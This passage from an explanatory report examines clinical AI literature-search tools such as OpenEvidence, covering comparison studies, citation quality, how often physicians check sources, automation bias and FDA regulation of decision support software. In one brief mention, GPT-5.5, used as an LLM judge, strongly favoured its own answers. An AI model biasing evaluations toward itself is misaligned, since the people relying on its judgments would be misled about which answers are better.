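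Longer answers tended to do better, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its comparisons. Length may explain much of its poor result, since its accuracy score was about even (2.1 points) when its answer was longer. OpenEvidence led by 17.2 points on accuracy even when its answer was shorter, so length doesn't explain its lead. The lead was 33.8 points among physicians with OpenEvidence accounts and 22.6 among the others, so familiarity doesn't fully explain it either.

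### Rating sources without seeing them

OpenEvidence's largest lead in the main analysis, 38.8 points, was on source quality, but raters in that analysis saw no citations. They could see only the sources named in an answer's text. In a sample pair about blood tests after weight-loss surgery, for example, both answers mention guidance from a surgical society, and one names an online textbook. Otherwise, raters had to guess from how authoritative an answer sounded, or assume that an answer they agreed with had good sources. The lead therefore reflects their impression of the answers' authority rather than the quality of the references.

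The verifiability ratings have a similar problem, because physicians can't follow references that an answer doesn't include. When two physicians rated the same pair of answers, their agreement on verifiability was barely better than chance. Kappa, a measure on which 0% is chance agreement and 100% is perfect agreement, was 9% for verifiability and between 23% and 38% for the other measures. Random ratings would have produced a win difference near zero, so the 26.2-point difference reflects some shared preference, but the raters probably had different ideas of what makes an answer easy to verify.

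The 49 raters who saw citations provide better evidence on source quality and verifiability. Among them, OpenEvidence's lead rose to 59.3 points on source quality and 59.7 on verifiability. However, Feng and colleagues treated this as a secondary analysis because citation style might reveal which product wrote the answer. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was also larger in this group, although adding citations doesn't make the same text more accurate. That increase could be due to chance, because the two groups were different physicians and the margins of error overlap.

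Even these raters probably checked few references. They took a median of 127 seconds per comparison to read two answers and make five judgments. Their ratings suggest that OpenEvidence's reference lists look better to physicians than those of general-purpose models, but not that the cited papers support the answers.

### The companies respond

OpenEvidence criticized the NYU study within days and wrote to *Nature Medicine* to demand a retraction and a public apology (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). Nadler objected that the general-purpose models had trained on the test questions and answers, which OpenEvidence had chosen not to do. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of UpToDate's owner, argued that LLM judges "tend to reward family resemblance."

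These are good objections to the public tests, and the peer reviewers had raised them first, but they don't apply to the clinicians' blind ratings. OpenEvidence has also relied on exam results when they were favorable. In 2025 it announced that its AI had scored 100% on the US licensing exam, as Kucharski points out in *Benchmark bickering*.

UpToDate's objection to the third test, that the sample was small and others could not reproduce the results, was more relevant. NYU released its scoring rubric and some sample questions but not the full set, so outsiders can't check whether the 100 questions were typical. Feng and colleagues published all their questions, answers and ratings.

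The company also accused the NYU researchers of hiding a conflict of interest. It claimed that they had asked to use OpenEvidence's software in a competing product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, told Spichak that the team stood by the study and had disclosed its interests as the hospital and the journal required, but declined to comment further. The journal received the paper on 1 December 2025, but the date of the alleged request isn't public, so readers can't check which came first. If the accusation is true, the researchers should have told readers about the request. The conflict would cast more doubt on the choice of questions than on the scores from clinicians who didn't know which system they were rating.

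OpenEvidence had a direct interest in the second study. According to *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026), an article in STAT News, the company approached the researchers three days after the NYU paper came out. It supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the authors works for OpenEvidence. They fixed their analysis plan in advance and analyzed the results without knowing which system was which. These precautions protect against a biased analysis, but they can't correct for a biased sample of questions or raters. The company disclosed its role, and there is no evidence that it manipulated either sample.

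### Why did the results differ?

The studies may disagree because their questions came from different users. NYU's came from clinicians using a general-purpose chatbot, and the other study's came from OpenEvidence users. Clinicians may send different kinds of questions to each, and OpenEvidence has a strong incentive to tune its product to the questions it receives. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's questions tended to be short, whereas those in the second study were far longer. But the random sample of 20 questions that Feng and colleagues published consists of single sentences and fragments, such as "Management of pelvic inflammatory disease". Length is therefore a doubtful explanation unless NYU's questions were even shorter.

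The choice of questions can't fully explain the disagreement, because both studies also used HealthBench. OpenEvidence lost to the general-purpose models in NYU's test but led them by 14.1 points on accuracy when Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions. NYU used LLM judges with a fixed list of criteria, so the method of judging may have mattered more here than the questions.

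Feng and colleagues also tested LLMs as judges by having GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude make the same comparisons as the physicians. The models generally ranked OpenEvidence first, as the physicians did, but ranked the other systems differently. GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers. LLM judges are therefore unreliable, but they don't always favor general-purpose models over clinical tools.

The studies also presented the answers differently. NYU's raters saw each system's own formatting, which the researchers kept because it affects how easily a clinician can use an answer. Feng and colleagues displayed all answers in the same format, which may have reduced OpenEvidence's disadvantage on clarity. Formatting probably explains only part of the disagreement. If OpenEvidence's score in the NYU study is a simple average of the four measures, leaving out clarity raises it from 3.24 to about 3.37,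 still below the general-purpose models' overall scores.

The results may have reversed because OpenEvidence improved between the two studies. The NYU team typed its real questions into the website in February 2026, while Feng and colleagues used a direct software connection in June. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first in the NYU study and behind OpenEvidence in the later one. Since both studies tested the same version of Gemini, a weaker version is unlikely to explain the reversal.

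The raters also had different tasks. NYU's clinicians scored answers one at a time and aren't known to have been matched to questions in their specialties, while the other study's specialists chose between two answers. Specialists are better able to notice an error in their own field, but clinicians often use these tools for questions outside their field, where they would judge an answer more as NYU's raters did.

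### A third comparison: NOHARM

A larger test favors the clinical tools. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, updated July 2026), researchers from Stanford, Harvard and elsewhere adapted 100 cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and made ten variations of each that shouldn't change the advice. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much each would help or harm the patient. Software then compared each system's advice with these ratings. The software agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

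The four clinical tools, from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health, made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for 20 general-purpose and other LLMs. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an essential test. A doctor won't find an omission by checking each sentence of a summary against its source.

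These percentages are not rates of harm to patients. The cases were difficult enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, and the software often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. The study didn't evaluate citations or include UpToDate.

Some companies allowed automated testing only after the researchers had published sample cases and the scoring method. To check whether this could have distorted the results, the researchers trained one model on the published cases and gave another the published answers. Both did almost perfectly on the published cases but much worse on the private ones, and none of the companies' products showed this pattern. This makes memorization unlikely, though a company could still have adjusted its product to give more complete plans, which score higher.

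AMBOSS advertised its 2.9% rate as the lowest of any system, but the differences between the four clinical tools were not statistically significant. Doximity says in *Which AI gives the safest medical advice* that its tool also beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which are newer than the models in the two June studies. That comparison used NOHARM's cases, so it does not repeat either June study with newer models.

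### Do clinicians give better answers with these tools?

A good answer helps a patient only if the clinician uses it well. The NOHARM researchers also ran a randomized trial with 101 US physicians, mostly internists, family doctors and emergency physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Plans scored modestly higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but many of the AI systems still scored higher alone than the physicians did with AI.

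The transcripts help explain this. Physicians who used GPT-5.4 sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added all its appropriate suggestions, the combined plans would have been better than both the physicians' own plans and GPT-5.4's advice. The physicians' plans and the model's advice each contained useful ideas missing from the other.

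The trial doesn't show how much a clinical search tool helps, since the researchers assigned nobody to use one. When physicians could choose, they used OpenEvidence in 22.3% of their responses and other outside chatbots in 19.8%, according to an OpenEvidence press release. The researchers found that only some of the chosen resources were associated with better scores. Those associations don't establish that the tools helped, because physicians who choose a particular tool may also differ in skill.

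*Real-World Validation of Arkangel AI* (Castano Villegas, Monsalve and colleagues, 2026), a smaller trial, assigned physicians to answer 16 open-ended questions about four cases either with Arkangel AI, which retrieves medical evidence and writes an answer from it, or with traditional searches. Specialists who didn't know which method each physician had used scored the answers. The median score was 2.83 with Arkangel AI and 2.46 without it. The tool didn't save a significant amount of time.

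However, only 71 of the 202 physicians finished the trial, and the researchers analyzed only those 71. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but they may not stay comparable if different kinds of people drop out of each. For example, if less able physicians dropped out more often when they had Arkangel AI, the tool would look better than it is. After the researchers adjusted for the physicians' backgrounds, the estimated benefit was no longer statistically significant (odds ratio 2.42, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 7.16). The result is promising, but the trial was too small and lost too many participants to settle the question.

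iatroX's *OpenEvidence's PRECISE Trial* describes another randomized trial, which compares OpenEvidence with GPT-4. Its results will be of limited use for choosing between current products, because GPT-4 is so old.

### Does any study measure patient outcomes?

None of these comparisons or trials measured whether patients recovered sooner, had fewer complications or lived longer. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the NYU study, told Spichak that researchers don't yet have enough evidence to say that any of these tools makes patients better off.

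The closest evidence comes from a different kind of tool, an LLM that reviewed clinicians' decisions and suggested changes. Kucharski describes a study of its use in nearly 1,500 visits to primary care clinics in Kenya. Its recommendations followed local guidelines in 99% of cases, and it corrected potentially risky decisions in about 8% of visits. Clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggested edits to their records. When they acted on its suggestions, they were more likely to adopt harmful ones than beneficial ones. An accurate tool can therefore do less good than its accuracy suggests, though clinicians may treat answers to their own questions differently from unrequested advice.

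A trial of patient outcomes would have to be large. Suppose 2% of patients suffer a serious complication and a search tool would reduce this to 1.8%. By a standard approximation, a trial needs about 16p(1 − p)/d² patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference, where p is the average of the two complication rates and d is the difference between them. That is roughly 75,000 patients per group, and more if the trial assigns whole clinics or hospitals to use the tool. Jonathan Chen, one of the NOHARM researchers, also told Palmer that the technology changes before such trials can finish.

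Nadler has proposed comparing readmissions, medical errors, malpractice claims and deaths across health systems that happened to adopt different tools. This would be quicker and could include far more patients. But hospitals that adopt a tool early may also have more money, different patients or better staffing, and researchers would have to separate those effects from the tool's.

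## What do citations, and their failures, do to trust and checking?

Citations make people trust an AI answer more, even when the cited pages have nothing to do with the question, and readers seldom look at those pages. Physicians who do read the cited passages make better decisions on average, but they often abandon a correct answer when a passage seems to support a wrong one.

### Do citations make an answer more convincing?

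In March 2024, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect trust among 303 members of the public, not clinicians, recruited through an online research platform. Each participant asked ten questions of their own and rated the trustworthiness of ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no citations, one citation or five. Of those shown citations, some got web pages that a Google search had matched to the answer, and others got pages picked at random from earlier participants' questions.

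People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them. According to the researchers, even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

Participants seldom inspected the citations. Each citation was a small number that revealed a web address when they held the mouse over it. They did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), and they rated those answers lower. When the citations they inspected were random, the average rating was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations.

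The researchers didn't assign anyone to check, so people may have checked the answers they already doubted. This means the results don't establish that checking lowers trust. The researchers also favor this reading, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them. Seeing a web address doesn't verify an answer either, since the reader still doesn't know what the page says.

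Physicians don't seem to be good at judging the quality of sources. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians assessed LLM answers to complex medical dilemmas, and their satisfaction did not correlate with objective measures of citation quality. The paper concludes that physicians should not serve as gatekeepers for information from clinical decision support tools.

### What happens when physicians read the sources?

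The most relevant experiment for clinical search is by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a retrieval tool for dermatology that answers from guidelines and a textbook and shows the passages it used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and its passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer or keep it.

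The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from the physicians thinking about each question twice.

The table covers the decisions in which the physician and the tool disagreed and one of them was right.

| Situation | At least one passage seemed to support the tool | No passage seemed to support the tool |
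|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, tool right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, tool wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians were good at resisting a wrong answer when its sources looked irrelevant, but when a source looked supportive, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. They weren't careless, since the study made them judge every passage and the software highlighted the relevant sentences. It also hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook, so the sources' prestige can't explain the result.

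The bottom row contains only 48 decisions, so the percentages are imprecise. The researchers also didn't control which answers came with convincing passages, and difficult questions may lead to both plausible passages and unsure physicians. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by the answer may have read its sources more generously. Chanda and colleagues argue that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer. This is mostly right, but they marked answers against exam keys, and a recent guideline can support an answer that an old key marks wrong.

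Still, the finding matters for safety. A physician has reason to doubt an answer that cites an invented paper or one about knee surgery, but citing a paper on the right drug and disease makes the answer more believable, even if the paper doesn't establish the claim.

### When readers can't trace a claim

Two interview studies from 2026 describe what people do when they can't tell where an answer came from. Neither is about clinicians.

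For *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), Gautam, Choi and their co-authors watched 15 researchers think aloud while using AI literature tools. The participants were mostly doctoral students, and the group's fields ranged from astrophysics to library science. Nine worried that they couldn't see where the information came from or how the tool had chosen it. One participant said of an irrelevant reference, "I'm sure that's a real citation, but there really is no connection."

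Gautam and Choi write that without traceability it was "impossible" for participants to adopt the tools' citations and summaries. Ten participants still used AI, but only for low-stakes tasks, and eight checked names, years and citations by hand, sometimes more than once. All 15 also used shortcuts, such as whether they recognized an author. Recognizing authors may not help clinicians outside their specialty, such as a surgeon with a question about diabetes.

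Vasu, Doneva and Ineichen (2026), in *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence*, interviewed 13 people in Switzerland who use evidence from animal research, including scientists, regulators and animal welfare officers. The only one with a clinical profession was a veterinarian at an animal protection organization. A corporate animal welfare officer had stopped using AI to find papers after finding too many invented sources, while a drug company scientist had replaced most manual searching with AI. Several interviewees found that AI made papers easier to find but added work because they had to check them.

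If missing provenance puts people off, showing more of it might help. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, tested an interface that splits both the AI's answer and the source papers into single claims and matches them up. It marks unsupported claims in the answer and claims in the papers that the answer left out. Twenty-six subject experts from a research organization, rather than clinicians, used it to edit LLM-written text and did a similar task with ordinary citations.

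Participants trusted the LLM significantly less after using PaperTrail, but they edited its text no more than they did with ordinary citations. They were also no more or less confident in the finished version. Many liked the idea of the detailed breakdown but found it cluttered the screen, especially when they had limited time. The researchers conclude that people kept relying on the LLM to avoid a mentally tiring task.

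However, the measure of editing was a crude one based on Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Correcting a dose from "5 mg" to "2.5 mg" takes two insertions, while rewording a paragraph can take hundreds of changes. Participants could have fixed more of the serious errors with PaperTrail without visibly changing the score. The result is good evidence that warnings can lower trust without prompting much rewriting, but weaker evidence that they fail to prevent mistakes.

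### How many clinicians say they check?

Surveys differ widely on how often people verify AI output. The most pessimistic, *The Verification Gap* (Sajjad, Mirza and colleagues, 2026), asked 373 medical students, doctors and faculty in Pakistan in May 2026 about academic and research work, not patient care. Of the respondents, 59.2% usually did not verify AI output before using it, 31.6% verified selected parts and 1.3% verified nearly everything.

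Of the respondents, 85.8% had found, after checking, that some AI output was incorrect or fabricated, and said this had changed how they used AI. Yet when asked what they would do after finding one fabricated reference in an AI-written text, 54.2% said they would remove that reference and keep the rest. Another 16.9% would carry on because they expect occasional errors, and only 26.5% would verify everything else first.

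Keeping the rest is a poor bet, because unsupported statements tend to cluster, as SourceCheckup's results showed.

In the survey, 59.2% of respondents said they usually don't verify and 85.8% said they changed their habits after finding an error, so at least 45% must have said both. Both answers can be true, because these respondents may have switched to another tool or stopped asking for references, neither of which involves more checking. It is harder to reconcile the 93.8% who had personally found false output with the 40.2% who had never heard that AI may fabricate scientific information. At least a third of respondents gave both of those answers. Some people probably read the questions quickly or understood them differently from the researchers.

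Sajjad and colleagues recruited through WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn, and nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. The sample was unusual in that 97% had taken part in research, 71% were in one province, and Claude was the most popular tool, which the researchers attribute to their own network. They described the survey as anonymous but individually recontacted the first 24 respondents to ask questions they had left out. Respondents also reported their own habits, and people usually exaggerate good habits, so the true rate of checking may be even lower.

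The option that 59.2% chose also combines using AI "mainly to save time, energy, and effort" with usually not verifying its output. Someone who strongly agreed with the first half might have picked it despite checking now and then.

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Training*, Park, Beck Dallaghan and colleagues (2026) found much more checking among medical students and residents in Illinois, whom they surveyed between February and May 2025. Of those who used AI, 67% said they checked its output against textbooks or other validated sources at least most of the time, and 77% said they verified its references that often. But only 49 of 347 eligible trainees replied, 36 of them students, and conscientious users may have been more likely to respond.

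Practicing specialists gave similar answers when ZoomRx, a market research company, polled 70 US cancer and blood specialists. In its report, *Physicians Prefer AI at Critical Decision Moments*, 69% of those in practice for under 11 years said they always or usually cross-referenced AI output, compared with 56% of those with 11 to 20 years. These groups had only 31 and 23 members, so the gap could be due to chance. ZoomRx sells research to drug makers and was arguing that AI matters to their marketing.

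Differences between countries and types of work may explain part of the gap between Pakistan and Illinois, but differences between the survey questions probably explain more. Illinois trainees chose a frequency on a scale from "never" to "always", where "most of the time" is an easy, respectable answer. Respondents in Pakistan chose between descriptions of themselves, one of which included an excuse for not checking.

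Doctors can cross-reference an AI answer without verifying its citations, for example by getting an answer from OpenEvidence and then looking up the same topic in UpToDate. This can be a sensible check on the advice, and is often quicker than reading the cited papers, but it won't show whether the summary describes the cited trial accurately.

Checking rates also depend on whether a study counts people or answers. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, 42.1% of the participants who saw citations inspected at least one, but they did so for only 9.8% of answers. A survey that reported only the first figure would be accurate but could hide how many answers go unchecked. No published study has recorded how often clinicians open the references in a clinical search tool, though the companies that run these tools could measure this from their click records.

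### How long does checking take?

In the audit by Lotan and colleagues, OpenEvidence gave about 33 citations per answer. If it takes two minutes to open a citation and compare it with the summary, checking all 33 would take 66 minutes. The average physician in the JAMA study asked 37.1 questions per active month, so checking every citation would take about 41 hours a month, or an extra working week.

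Two minutes is an assumption, and probably a low one if the physician has to find out who took part in a trial. Many clinical decisions take less than two minutes. In the experiment *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians took a median of 106 seconds to choose a treatment in each complex case on paper.

A physician could check a random sample instead. If three of the 33 citations are bad and the physician checks m of them, the chance of missing all three is

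(33 − m)(32 − m)(31 − m) / (33 × 32 × 31).

With five checks, the physician has only about a 40% chance of finding a problem. Raising that chance above 90% takes 18 checks.

| What the physician checks | Time per answer | Time per month | Chance of finding at least one of three bad citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 33 citations | 66 minutes | 41 hours | 100% |
| 18 at random | 36 minutes | 22 hours | 92% |
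| Five at random | 10 minutes | 6 hours | 40% |
| The citation behind the decisive claim | 2 minutes | 1¼ hours | Depends on whether that citation is one of the three |

Only the last row, checking the decisive claim, fits into a working day. A claim is decisive if the treatment would change were it false. For the 79-year-old with failing kidneys, the decisive claim is that apixaban causes less bleeding than warfarin in people with kidney function as poor as hers. The physician opens the cited study, finds the bleeding results and checks whether it enrolled such patients. This takes two minutes, or six if the claim has three citations.

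This is a much better use of two minutes than a random check, but it leaves much of the summary unchecked. The summary may also give a dose or a warning about other medicines, which could be wrong. By the earlier estimate from SourceCheckup's results, when one randomly chosen statement in a sourced answer is supported, there is still about a 22% chance that another statement in that answer isn't. Checking citations also can't reveal omissions, the most common kind of severe error in the NOHARM study.

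The physician may also misjudge the source. Figures from Chanda and colleagues give a rough idea of how often. Three physicians rated the passages for each of 192 questions. CORA got 24 of the questions wrong, and for 11 of those, most of the physicians thought that at least one passage supported its answer.

A physician who rejected every answer without apparent support would have caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers, but would also have rejected 25 of the 168 right ones. The error rate would have fallen from 12.5% across all answers to 7.1% (11 of 154) among those accepted. A tool that makes different kinds of errors would give different figures, and a physician working alone may judge less reliably than a majority of three.

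Choosing which claim to check also takes knowledge. A kidney specialist will see at once that the summary's conclusion depends on who was in the trial. But clinicians ask many questions outside their own specialty, where it is harder to identify the decisive claim and judge the source.

### Do physicians follow wrong advice?

The clearest randomized evidence comes from *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases after completing 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered advice from ChatGPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice for three of the cases.

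Physicians' diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. These averages include three cases where both groups received good advice. If the errors had no effect on those cases, the loss on the other three was about 28 points.

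According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, using ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group consulted it. They could also use their usual references and had 75 minutes, more than 12 minutes per case, so haste alone is unlikely to explain the results. The trial shows that flawed advice is worse than good advice, but it had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. It also tested diagnosis rather than literature search, and the advice came without cited sources.

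Other experiments found the same effect with different kinds of AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

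In that experiment, which concerned images, the first ten suggestions were always right, to establish the product's credibility. A good search tool also gains credibility from a run of right answers, though no one plans it. A clinician who has had dozens of sound answers has less and less reason to open the sources, and may be least prepared when an error comes.

Some studies report much lower rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumor cells in tissue samples, and wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgment in about 7% of 560 assessments. Time pressure didn't make this happen more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right. Calculated the same way, the rate in the dermatology experiment would be only about 2% (17 of 736), even though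 physicians gave in to wrong answers with apparent support in 15 of 23 cases. The rate across all assessments measures how much harm a mostly accurate tool does overall, while the rate among wrong answers measures how well physicians guard against the tool's errors.

That protection is probably weakest where clinicians need it most. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to confirm, and that trainees and nonspecialists more often agree with wrong output.

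### What would make checking easier?

Tools could make checking faster by quoting the sentence that supports each claim, so the physician doesn't have to search the paper for it. If reading a quotation takes 15 seconds, a physician could get through 33 of them in about eight minutes instead of 66 minutes. But Zhang and colleagues found that a genuine quotation often supports only part of a claim. And if the tool quotes only a sentence about bleeding rates, the physician won't see that the trial excluded people with severe kidney disease.

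The dermatology experiment gives reason not to expect too much from quotations, because its physicians had the passages in front of them. But Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe a more encouraging experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources made them rely less on wrong ones. Sources plausibly help when a reader can see that they don't fit the answer, and mislead when the mismatch is subtle.

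Chanda and colleagues therefore suggest that tools should show whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject. They also propose a warning when the search finds little of use, and a compulsory check before a physician changes an answer. They have not tested any of these proposals. A compulsory check would annoy clinicians if it appeared with every answer, so it would have to be rare enough that they take it seriously.

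Tools could also show how uncertain their answers are. Seven of the 15 researchers interviewed by Gautam and Choi complained that AI sounds equally sure whether or not a clear answer exists. The trials that Martin-Boyle and colleagues review have mixed results. In some, signals of uncertainty helped people catch errors or rely less on wrong answers. In another, marking uncertain words reduced over-reliance but often slowed people down, and it did not reliably help them accept good advice and reject bad advice.

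Specific statements, such as "None of these trials enrolled patients on dialysis," would probably help physicians more than a general score such as "80% confident," because they identify what to worry about. The people Vasu and colleagues interviewed asked for something similar, a description of which literature the tool had searched and what evidence was missing. Such statements would also need checking, since the same model would write them.

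Training is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. *Teaching the Atomic Sentence Method for Source-Verified, AI-Assisted Literature Synthesis* (Liu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-day workshop for 18 health professionals in Taiwan. Participants learned to break a paper into self-contained statements of at most 25 words, each with the author, year and page. They then compared every statement with the original PDF and discarded any that failed the check. All 18 finished the workshop and would recommend it, but the researchers did not test whether it made their citations more accurate.

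The method suits someone writing a review or a hospital protocol better than a doctor between appointments. Even for writers it would be a big change, because medical authors have never routinely checked every reference against its source. Liu, Chu and colleagues cite an analysis that found errors in about a quarter of the citations in medical journal articles. Those errors had nothing to do with generative AI, so AI tools have added to an old problem.

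More general training looks less promising. The physicians in the automation bias trial had 20 hours of it and still followed bad advice, although they might have done worse without it. In the Pakistan survey, 56.3% of people with formal research training usually didn't verify AI output, compared with 62.1% of those without, but the difference could easily be due to chance. People who know they should check may still not have time.

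Librarians can run a separate search to find what a summary left out, which a clinician can't find by checking its citations. In *Comparing Five Generative AI Chatbots' Answers to LLM-Generated Clinical Questions*, chatbots left out key information found in evidence summaries by medical information scientists and added other information. The researchers had not yet checked whether the additions were correct, so some may have improved on the experts' work.

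A librarian can't review all 37 of a physician's questions each month, and a reviewed answer would often come too late for the patient. Review would help more if a hospital asked its librarians to check the answers to its most common treatment questions and share the results, so that one careful search could serve hundreds of clinicians. The librarians would have to repeat the work as the evidence changed, and a clinician who asked the tool the same question might still get a different answer from the one the librarians had checked.

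## Does any regulator check these tools before clinicians use them?

Regulators usually don't check these tools before clinicians use them. In the United States, a company can decide for itself that its literature search tool is exempt from medical device regulation and release it without showing it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The exemption applies only if clinicians can check the basis for the tool's recommendations.

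### The US exemption

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Manufacturers are responsible for complying, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) notes in a discussion of consumer health chatbots.

In December 2016, Congress exempted some decision support software by adding section 520(o) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (govinfo, *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j*). Congress wanted to avoid over-regulating fast-changing technology, according to comments the Federation of American Hospitals later sent to the FDA (FAH (2020)). The FDA divides the exemption, paragraph (1)(E), into four conditions, and software must meet all four to qualify.

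| Condition | What the law requires | Does a literature search tool meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The software does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from sources such as heart monitors | Yes, unless it also interprets scans or heart tracings |
| Information | It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as patient details, peer-reviewed studies and guidelines | Yes |
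| Advice | It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Yes if it offers options, but doubtful if it gives a single instruction |
| Independent review | It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on it | Open to dispute |

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads these conditions. For example, one blood glucose result counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyzes it is a device. "Health professional" includes nurses and pharmacists but not patients, so software that gives treatment recommendations to patients is a device. OpenEvidence's requirement that users attest that they are licensed therefore also helps keep the product within the exemption.

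When a product combines exempt functions with device functions, the FDA may regulate only the device functions, although it can consider how the exempt functions affect them.

### Is a list of citations enough?

Under the FDA's interpretation, a list of citations probably isn't enough for independent review. The agency recommends that makers describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and how well it did in validation studies. The software should also alert the clinician when patient information is missing.

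Two of the FDA's examples closely resemble a literature search tool. In the first, software searches a database of clinical studies and ranks cancer drugs for a particular patient. This software is exempt because it explains how it selected the studies, identifies their full reports, summarizes the strength of each study and shows which ones best match the patient. In the second, software ranks depression treatments in much the same way, but it is a device because the clinician can't get the full reports and the software doesn't identify the best-matching studies or show the warnings on the drugs' labels.

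Current search tools fall between these examples. They name and link their sources, but a clinician without a journal subscription may reach only an abstract, and the FDA doesn't say whether linking to a paywalled paper counts as making the full report available. OpenEvidence's EvidenceGrade grades the evidence for a whole answer with one letter, whereas the cancer software describes each study. Clinicians know only in outline how OpenEvidence chooses papers. A tool could therefore cite real papers accurately and still not explain enough about how it selected them.

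Toolmakers have good counterarguments. The guidance isn't binding, and the FDA accepts other approaches if they enable independent review. The law also depends on what the maker intends, so a company that links every claim to a source can argue that it wants clinicians to check, even if they rarely do. The FDA notes that developers may sometimes need usability tests to check whether their design meets the condition. Such a test would be the obvious way to settle the argument for any one product.

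The "basis" of a recommendation is also unclear when it comes from an LLM. When conventional software applies a guideline, the basis is the guideline and the rule that matches it to the patient. An LLM's advice may not come from the trial cited for it. A clinician can check whether the trial supports the advice, but not whether it led the model to give that advice. The problem predates these tools. *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (Evans and Ossorio, 2018) asked whether decision support software could explain itself in terms a doctor could understand.

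The FDA also holds that software intended for urgent decisions can't meet the condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It cites automation bias, which it expects to increase under time pressure. But clinicians can lack time outside emergencies too, since checking every citation in a typical OpenEvidence answer would take over an hour.

### What the FDA changed in 2026

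The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. Under the 2022 version, software generally had to offer a list of options to qualify for the exemption. The main change is that the FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the agency doesn't define "clinically appropriate".

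The FDA also seems to expect less disclosure than before. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call the 2022 requirements almost impossible to meet and welcome the new emphasis on giving clinicians the most important information without overloading them. That emphasis would suit a busy doctor, but a company could also use it to justify saying little about how its search works. The FDA made the changes without seeking public comment, and the lawyers question whether it put innovation ahead of patient safety.

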